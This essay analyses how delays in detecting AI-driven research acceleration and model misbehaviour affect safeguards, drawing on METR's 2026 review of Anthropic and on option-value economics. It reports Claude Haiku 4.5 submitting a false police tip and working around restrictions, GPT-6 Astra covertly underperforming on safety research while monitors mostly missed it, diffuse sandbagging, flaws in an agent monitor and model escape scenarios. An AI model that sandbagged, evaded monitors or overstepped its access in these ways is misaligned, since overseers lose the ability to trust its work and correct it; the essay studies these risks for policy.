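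Detection of acceleration or misbehaviour, and the response to it, can be delayed for different reasons. A company may lack the right monitor, or a warning may not reach the people in charge in time, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose, and even if they find out, they may have no power to intervene.

### How far models move during a delay

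Whether a lag of three months is short depends on how fast the models are changing. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had by then reached about 27 hours. At that doubling rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over a lag of *m* months.

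| Detection lag | Growth factor | A 27-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 272 hours |

Growth compounds over each delay between a problem and the response to it. If a company takes one month to notice a problem, outsiders take another three to hear of it and a regulator takes two more to act, growth over the six months is a factor of 1.2 × 1.8 × 1.5, or about 3.2. To keep growth below a factor of 1.5, the whole process has to take less than 2.1 months, and the wait for a quarterly report alone can be longer than that. If faster research halved the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, a three-month delay would allow as much growth as a six-month delay does now.

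A time horizon describes what a model can do when asked, on tasks with answers that a computer can check. It does not measure danger, because it leaves out the model's goals, its permissions and how closely anyone is watching it. It may also exaggerate how well a model does research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

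How much the same growth matters depends on how long the task would take a person. If a skilled person would need 40 hours to find a way around a company's monitoring, a model with a 27-hour horizon would probably fail, but its successor three months later would have better than even odds. If the task took five hours or 500, the same three months would change the odds much less. The table is most useful for estimating how quickly an assessment goes out of date.

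### Anthropic's threshold from February to November 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. In a risk report that month, it still judged the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field to be very low. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

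Anthropic revised the threshold in July, adopting the "observe or expect" wording, and published another risk report in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public text with the confidential version that METR read. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

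In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which became public on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. The same day, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had just written in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met it.

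If METR is right about July, almost four months passed between the crossing and the declaration, enough for time horizons to double. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November, whatever prompted it, came four and a half months after 15 July, enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 2.4. Anthropic's own estimate was already close to two in August, so very little of this delay came from the company failing to notice. Most of it came between when the company knew and when the public did. A duty to publish the central estimate would have shortened that part of the delay, unlike better measurement inside Anthropic.

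### What METR measured

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the report in detail.

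The main public evidence on acceleration comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR settled on about two and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

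METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible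 interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

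Retellings sometimes left out the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

### Why Anthropic's two November statements are compatible

In the same month that Anthropic declared the threshold met, it judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that sets out the model's test results, that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible, because a company can reasonably expect a doubling next year before it has seen one. In the filing, Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, whereas the system card covered only Claude Mythos 5.2.

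METR's figures are consistent with that position. An acceleration of 1.9 means progress rose by 0.9 times the old rate. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, and progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate. AI then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9/1.18). Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and also twice the fastest rate Anthropic achieved without significant help from AI.

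In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues from the same material that Anthropic had instead already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Neither reading is unreasonable, since the best estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends well above two. Because of the word "expect", Anthropic did not have to settle the question before acting.

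### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A trigger for safeguards on automated AI research should respond to AI speeding up research, but model progress can also accelerate for other reasons. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic's acceleration may reflect the same improvement in reinforcement learning a year later.

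METR attributes the faster pace to AI largely on evidence the public cannot see, so outsiders cannot directly rule out other explanations, such as a one-time gain from reasoning. METR allowed for non-AI causes in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main reason the faster pace has continued. A one-time gain from reasoning would not easily explain that continuation if the gain had already ended. However, the faster pace also continued after the break in 2024.

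dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate, also fitted the scores well. dprkay suspects that METR is right about the current pace but that for much of 2026 the figure was nearer 1.5. Part of the difficulty is that a new model does not speed up research on the day it arrives. Researchers need time to learn how to use it, and improvements to pretraining may take three to six months to show up in a finished model. By the time benchmark scores rise faster, the change in how people work is already months old.

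The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that companies have targeted and where a computer can check answers. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML, but had too little earlier data to be sure.

A doubling also does not show what will happen next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. The doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra research labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

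### Models that outsiders cannot see

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that only Anthropic could use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the case for a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, can be made only by leaving out the internal models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. nostalgebraist replies that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in public scores too. Both agree that the pace changed, but someone who can see only public models has fewer data points and gets each one later.

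Anthropic discloses some of what it holds back. Its August risk report covered an unreleased system it called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). dprkay's reading of METR's graph puts Model 2 and an early version of a Model 3 each only 1.6 to 1.7 points above a public model with the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at the current pace of about 29 points a year.

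A gap of three weeks would be a small part of the total lag, but it would grow if a company held its best model back for longer. Six months at the present rate amounts to about 14 points, as much as Anthropic's models gained in almost a year under the old trend. Benchmark scores also don't measure the difference in scale between internal and customer use. A company can run far more copies of a model on its own research than any customer could afford.

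### Misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work

Acceleration shows up as a trend in the data. Misbehaviour is harder to detect because it may be a single action among a billion, or may look exactly like a failed attempt at a hard task.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

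The problem arose because Haiku 4.5 had access to the live internet and nobody caught its false tip promptly. The recipient could not have raised the alarm, because a false tip from an AI looks much like one from a person. The length of task the model could complete had little to do with the problem, since it was far from Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Astra's output did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly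 missed the underperformance.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap, so a clean result for one model did not predict the result for the next.

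Such behaviour is hard to catch partly because a single failure is almost no evidence of it. Astra failed 90% of the items under one description and 84% under the other, so a failure is only 1.07 times as likely when the model is holding back (0.90/0.84). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 490 independent items under each description. A team that graded 20 pairs a week as part of its normal work would take more than five months. With automatic grading the same test might take a day, so the delay comes mostly from not knowing which comparison to make.

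Anthropic's risk assessment describes a similar threat, "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. In its August report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from this was likely to be mitigated. The report distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which looks for problems after an action, from interventions that block the action beforehand. Blocking has no detection lag when it works, but it is much better suited to stopping a model from visiting a forbidden website than from running a mediocre experiment, because no individual step of the experiment breaks a rule.

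Monitors can have faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents until 21 July, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Written reviews catch less. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. They published their review on 20 October, about two months after the public version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find a weak argument in it, but they will not find a false tip that the company itself has missed.

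### Signals that come earlier

The Anthropic case also offers some support for late triggers. A few outsiders with access to internal data found the acceleration after 11 weeks of work and published a week later. They also showed that the public version of a company document had understated it. This was METR's first assessment of the kind. A permanent team that already had the data could update the estimate much faster, perhaps monthly, and could warn someone with the power to act before publishing.

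Benchmark scores are also among the last things to change. Cotra works backwards from them. If training compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Progress in algorithms depends in turn on research labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

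algorithmic speed-up = √(labour speed-up × experiment-compute speed-up).

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must become nine times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine, allowing for uncertainty in the original doubling. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour, and Cotra's final guess is about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. These figures depend heavily on the assumed formula, but they suggest that researchers' productivity has to change a lot before the overall pace changes much, so productivity should give an earlier warning.

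Some of that warning was public by the summer of 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note dated 8 July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. The note gave Kwa's personal opinion, which some colleagues disputed.

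By Cotra's formula, doubling output would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by about 20%. Kwa's result was a lower bound, so it could not show that Anthropic had reached its threshold, but it could have justified a closer look four months before METR's report. A two-level trigger could use evidence like this, with productivity figures prompting an investigation and the overall pace prompting a limit.

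A forecast can remove the lag if it gives enough warning. If it takes four months in total for the company to notice a change, for outsiders to learn of it and for someone to act, the forecast must come at least four months ahead. Three months' warning would still leave the response a month late. Extrapolating from Anthropic's own figures, Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. A government that trusted this forecast could start preparing now.

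Forecasts of this acceleration were mostly too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A trigger that relied on those forecasts would not have fired. Anthropic's trigger could fire on an expected speed-up, yet it fired almost four months after the date by which METR thinks the observed speed-up alone might have been enough. A forecast helps only if the company makes it honestly and announces it promptly.

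### False alarms and misses

A more sensitive trigger fires earlier but also raises more false alarms. Triggers based on aggregate figures are especially prone to them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. An industry-wide measure of AI capabilities could mislead a regulator in the same way.

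How much evidence to demand depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a miss does harm *M*, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the danger is real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10% if a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50% if they would be equally harmful.

METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether it meets a threshold of two depends on the standard of proof. A rule that required the whole interval to lie above two would not have been triggered, and neither would a rule based on the best estimate, which is 0.1 too low. A rule that applied as soon as the data could not exclude a doubling would have been triggered, probably well before November. None of these rules is more scientific than the others. The legislature or company that writes the trigger has to choose one in advance,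 or the argument over 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" will happen again at every threshold.

AI capabilities keep growing while evaluators wait for better data. If new models appear at regular intervals and their scores are equally noisy, the uncertainty in a trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power of 1.5. METR had about 12 months of scores since October 2025. To halve the uncertainty in the new trend, it would need about 19 months of scores. Time horizons would grow almost fourfold in those seven extra months, and the company would already have replaced the models that the estimate describes.

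## Can the harm be undone, and what does acting early cost?

A late discovery matters less if the company can still fix the problem. A company that learns after seven months that its agents have been wasting computing power can stop them that day, but it cannot undo the theft of its model weights if it learns of that seven months late. The case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on which harms people can reverse, and on what the company would lose by acting early if the danger turns out not to be real.

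### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a decision of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), asking whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much it will be worth undeveloped. The owner can develop a preserved area later but cannot restore a developed one. If people will know more in future, preserving the area has an extra benefit because it keeps the choice open until then. Economists call this benefit option value.

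Suppose logging a forest would earn its owner $60 million. A survey next year will show whether the standing forest is worth $100 million or $10 million, which are equally likely. Logging now is worth slightly more than committing now to keep the forest, which would be worth $55 million on average. Waiting for the survey is better than either, because the owner can then keep the forest if it is worth $100 million and log it if it isn't. That is worth $80 million on average, $20 million more than logging now. Waiting would lose this advantage if the survey could not change the owner's decision, or if the owner could restore a logged forest for free. If waiting a year cost more than $20 million in lost income, logging now would be better.

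The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. A planner who replaces an uncertain future value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. In the example, that planner would compare $60 million with $55 million and cut down the trees. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

Training a dangerous model is like logging the forest, because a company that postpones training can still train the model later, but one that loses control of the weights cannot get them back. The time lost to a delay can't be recovered either, and in those months a rival may take the lead or a patient may die waiting for a treatment.

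In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma, and recommended making decisions that people could correct cheaply if wrong.

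In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the same dilemma to explain Anthropic's record on regulation. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips.

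By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, including a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. He thought even stricter rules could wait: "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Five months later, he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. Collingridge's dilemma usually develops over decades, but in AI there may be only a few months between knowing too little to act and having too little time to act.

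### A two-period example

Suppose a government can protect the public from a possible danger now, or wait a year and decide then. The danger is real with probability *p* and would do harm *D*. Acting now costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and in this example it prevents all of the harm. If the government waits and the danger is real, it can still prevent the harm in a share *d* of cases by paying *C* then, but in the rest it is too late.

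Waiting saves the government *C* unless it has to pay later, which happens with probability *pd*. The expected saving is therefore *C*(1 − *pd*). The expected harm from waiting too long is *p*(1 − *d*)*D*. Acting early is better if

*p*(1 − *d*)*D* > *C*(1 − *pd*).

Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real, the harm would be $1 trillion, and protection costs $10 billion. Acting early then costs $10 billion. If the government waits and can still avert half the dangerous cases, the expected cost is about $25 billion, nearly all of it from harm. If it can avert 90% of them, the expected cost is only about $5.5 billion. So even though the danger is probably not real, the government should wait only if it expects to avert more than about 81% of the dangerous cases later (*d* > 0.81).

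Whether the government should act early depends heavily on *p*. At 20%, waiting is better only if it averts more than 96% of the dangerous cases. At 1%, the expected harm is no larger than the cost of protection, so the government never does better by acting early. Much of the disagreement about safeguards may come from people putting different probabilities into the same calculation.

If the government waits, it can avert harm only by finding the problem in time and fixing it. If it finds 90% of dangerous cases in time and can fix 80% of those, *d* is 0.72, which is too low to justify waiting. Even perfect detection would raise *d* only to 0.80, just below the break-even point, so better monitoring alone cannot justify waiting when too many of the harms are permanent.

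The example also assumes that late protection costs no more than early protection. If late protection cost five times as much, the break-even point would rise only from 81% to 84%. A bigger problem is that late protection might not be ready in time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* estimated in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

### Which harms can a company reverse?

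Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides the threats from misaligned models in internal use into reversible and irreversible ones. It concludes that catastrophic harm from either kind is "likely to be mitigated", and gives a separate argument for each.

A safeguard that misses most sabotage attempts can still be nearly sufficient if the harm is reversible. Suppose a model tries to sabotage ten experiments, and staff have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and they can then go back and repair the rest. If a single successful attempt did permanent damage, staff would have to stop the first one, and the same safeguard would give them only a 30% chance of doing so.

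In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's argument that it could contain the damage if a model copied itself out of the company's systems. He sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, Anthropic's unreleased system, would be anything but "quite bad".

Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. That fits a flaw hidden in code, which staff can usually remove once they find it, but not stolen model weights, which a company may be unable to recover even if it notices the theft within the hour. The table sorts five possible harms from automated AI research by how far later action could reverse them.

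| Harm | Can later action reverse it? | What makes it worse over time |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No, because nobody can recall every copy | Thieves can copy the model again and improve it |
| A flaw passed to successor models | Mostly, if staff find it and still have a clean checkpoint and clean data | Each new generation builds on the flawed one |
| Leaked research methods | No, although the methods lose value as others discover them | Rivals can combine them with their own |
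| A lost lead | Sometimes | The new leader's models may speed up its research |
| A bad internal decision | Usually | Staff and agents continue to act on it |

Theft is especially serious when the stolen model can do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* warns that such a model could keep improving after it leaked, and might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. Thieves could also use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a team of skilled researchers. The paper acknowledges that the spread of AI might have benefits, such as better defences against misuse and less concentrated power, but still recommends caution until society can withstand catastrophic attacks.

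*Bare Minimum Mitigations* also warns that research agents could compromise an AI company's software in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". The cost of removing a flaw depends on how soon the company finds it. Suppose a flawed model produces training data for its successor, which does the same for the next model, and so on. The first successor costs $1 billion to train, and each later one costs twice as much as the one before. If staff find the flaw after one successor, they can retrain that model for $1 billion. After three successors, rebuilding the whole line would cost $7 billion and take months. At some point, managers might decide to keep the flawed models rather than pay to replace them, and a technically reversible harm would become permanent.

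Unlike a stolen model, a leaked method would usually have given the company an advantage for only a limited time. If rivals would have discovered it within six months anyway, the company loses at most six months of advantage. But the company cannot replace a leaked method as it can replace a leaked password.

A company that loses its lead may regain it with better ideas or more computing power, but that becomes harder if AI is speeding up research. Suppose the leader's models let it work four times as fast as people alone, and a rival's models let it work three times as fast as people alone. Each month, the gap between them grows by the amount of research people alone would do in a month.

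Managers can usually correct a bad internal decision quickly. If they let agents merge code without review and regret it, they can withdraw the permission the next day, although checking the code already merged will take longer. Publishing a model's weights is an exception, because published weights, like stolen ones, cannot be recalled.

In the two-period example, *d* is close to zero for stolen weights. Early protection would then be worth buying even at four times the cost, or $40 billion, because the expected harm is $50 billion. If staff could find and remove 95% of dangerous flaws before they did serious damage, waiting would be cheaper. Neither acting early nor waiting is therefore right for all the dangers of automated AI research.

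### The benefits that a delay postpones

Early action can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, any delay to AI will lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have been treated in time. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI will lead to cures that save 600,000 lives a year, and a safeguard delays all of them by two months. The delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. If the safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves lives overall if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ten-year pause would lead to six million deaths, so it would have to lower the probability by more than six points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people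 alive, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough for the same pause to save lives overall. Short delays are therefore much easier to justify than long ones, unless the worst case is human extinction.

These figures assume that delaying AI research by two months also delays every cure by two months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using existing models and discovering a drug is only part of the work. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process. If regulators accepted computer simulations in place of some slow experiments, as he suggests, patients might gain more time than they would lose to a waiting period for AI models. A pause of many years would be different, because today's models might not be good enough to find the cures.

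Slower progress could also hold back safety research. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that some of the most important risks may appear only in very advanced systems, which makes them hard to study in advance. Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, also thinks there is a real chance that AI will greatly speed up safety research. On this view, a company that stops too early will have safe models but learn little about dangerous ones. Lifland of the AI Futures Project is less hopeful and does not think companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing part of the research.

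The objection is strongest against a complete stop. A short waiting period delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and safety researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. A cap on capabilities research could even help them if the company gave them the computing power freed by the cap.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

A company that accepts a safeguard early also takes on a disadvantage that the rest of the industry does not. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise to keep its own risks low whatever others did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research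 on leading models, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends only on which company first builds a very powerful model. A careful company is ahead, and its model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing to improve its safeguards would halve this to 0.5%, but if a careless rival overtakes it during the pause, the chance will be 3%. If the probability of being overtaken is 20%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%, the same as without the pause. Pausing alone therefore reduces the risk if that probability is below 20% and increases it if the probability is higher. A rule that made both companies pause and improve their safeguards would avoid this problem.

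The argument therefore justifies a company's refusal to pause alone only if a rival is both close behind and much less careful. Anthropic would have to show that both conditions hold at the time. Karnofsky agrees that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could describe them in advance well enough to make a binding promise.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade governments to act, because of a "grey zone" in the evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company pauses in the grey zone, Karnofsky expects outsiders to see the pause as a false alarm and rivals to find it easier to raise money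 and hire staff.

Rivals might not want a general slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to race, but both would be better off if both held back. Karnofsky thinks the AI industry is different, since some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. The AI analyst known as ChrisGPT made the same point about Anthropic in August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the analyst thought Anthropic would most likely be first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks, unless it had an internal pause of its own.

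Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of calls for restraint from the leading company. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. But Karnofsky argues that the leader is also the most credible company to propose that everyone stop, because a company that is losing has an obvious reason to want that. Both points support giving the decision to a government, which could impose the same limit on the leader and its rivals.

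### The replies from those who want a longer slowdown

Supporters of a longer slowdown can accept most of Anthropic's argument, because if one company acting alone may fail, that is a reason to bind all of them. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies oversee all the leading developers and that countries agree on standards of evidence to prevent a race to the bottom. The two sides disagree about what to do before such an agreement exists.

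Amodei appears to think that the right choices within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland objects that the American lead over China is too short for that. If American companies are eight months ahead and pause for three months while Chinese companies continue, they will resume about five months ahead. If they pause for three years, they will be more than two years behind. A short pause might be feasible without China's cooperation, but the many-year slowdown that Lifland considers necessary would not be.

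Karnofsky's point about offering a draw counts against Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards, since China might have less reason to agree if the United States had already stopped. Neither has direct evidence of how the Chinese government would respond. Lifland's plan limits the harm if he is wrong about this, because American companies would resume work if the talks failed. In the example, the attempt would use up three of the eight months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the talks are to succeed and whether the remaining five months would be enough for careful work.

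Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is also a reason for strict security from the start. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China could close most of the gap even if American companies never paused. Protecting the weights helps the leading company keep its lead, though it may slow the company a little.

Amodei rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the collective-action argument, because if careless rivals would carry on, stopping might make the world less safe even then. The promise to stop would be more convincing if Anthropic explained why stopping would work in that case but not now.

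### When early action is itself hard to reverse

Option value favours early protection if the harm would be permanent but the protection could later be removed. This argument is weaker if the protection is also hard to remove. The next table uses the two-period example again, with a 5% chance that the danger is real.

| Assumption about early protection | Expected cost of acting early ($bn) | Waiting is better if it averts more than |
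|---|---|---|
| Works fully and costs $10 billion | 10 | 81% of dangerous cases |
| Fails in a tenth of dangerous cases | 15 | 71% |
| Half the cost is recoverable if the danger is not real | 5.25 | 90% |
| A rule outlasts its purpose and costs $30 billion if the danger is not real | 29 | 42% |

A temporary safeguard is therefore worth adopting on much weaker evidence than a permanent one. When a rule is hard to repeal, the government should adopt it early only if waiting would avert less than 42% of the dangerous cases. Stolen weights would still justify acting early, but many flaws in successor models would not.

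Even a voluntary rule can be hard to change. Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He thinks the old rules distorted the company's work in the meantime by concentrating attention on protecting model weights, perhaps at the expense of many smaller improvements to general security. The rules also implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models against the most capable states, which Karnofsky believed would require a pause of possibly several years. A law would probably take even longer to correct, because a legislature would have to agree to the change and companies that had adapted to the old rule might defend it.

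But rules that are easy to loosen may give little protection. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and called the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise. The commenter had also repeatedly told people that the promised security against states was unachievable. An unrealistic safeguard can therefore distort a company's work and, if the company later drops it, make the next promise harder to believe.

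Mowshowitz argues that nobody will dare to make a rule strict if it can never be relaxed. Mowshowitz would allow changes when there is good evidence for them, but would demand much more than companies do now, especially when a company wants to change a rule that is about to affect it.

An expiry date is one way to allow for correction without leaving the timing to the company. A law could impose a limit for two years and require the legislature to vote again to keep it. Opponents could then end the limit by blocking the vote, perhaps as models were becoming more dangerous. If the law instead continued until repeal, supporters could keep a useless limit in force by blocking the repeal. The better default depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse. A lapse in security could release model weights that nobody can recall, so security rules should continue unless legislators repeal them.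 A mistaken cap on research delays useful work every month it remains in force, so an expiry date is more attractive for caps.
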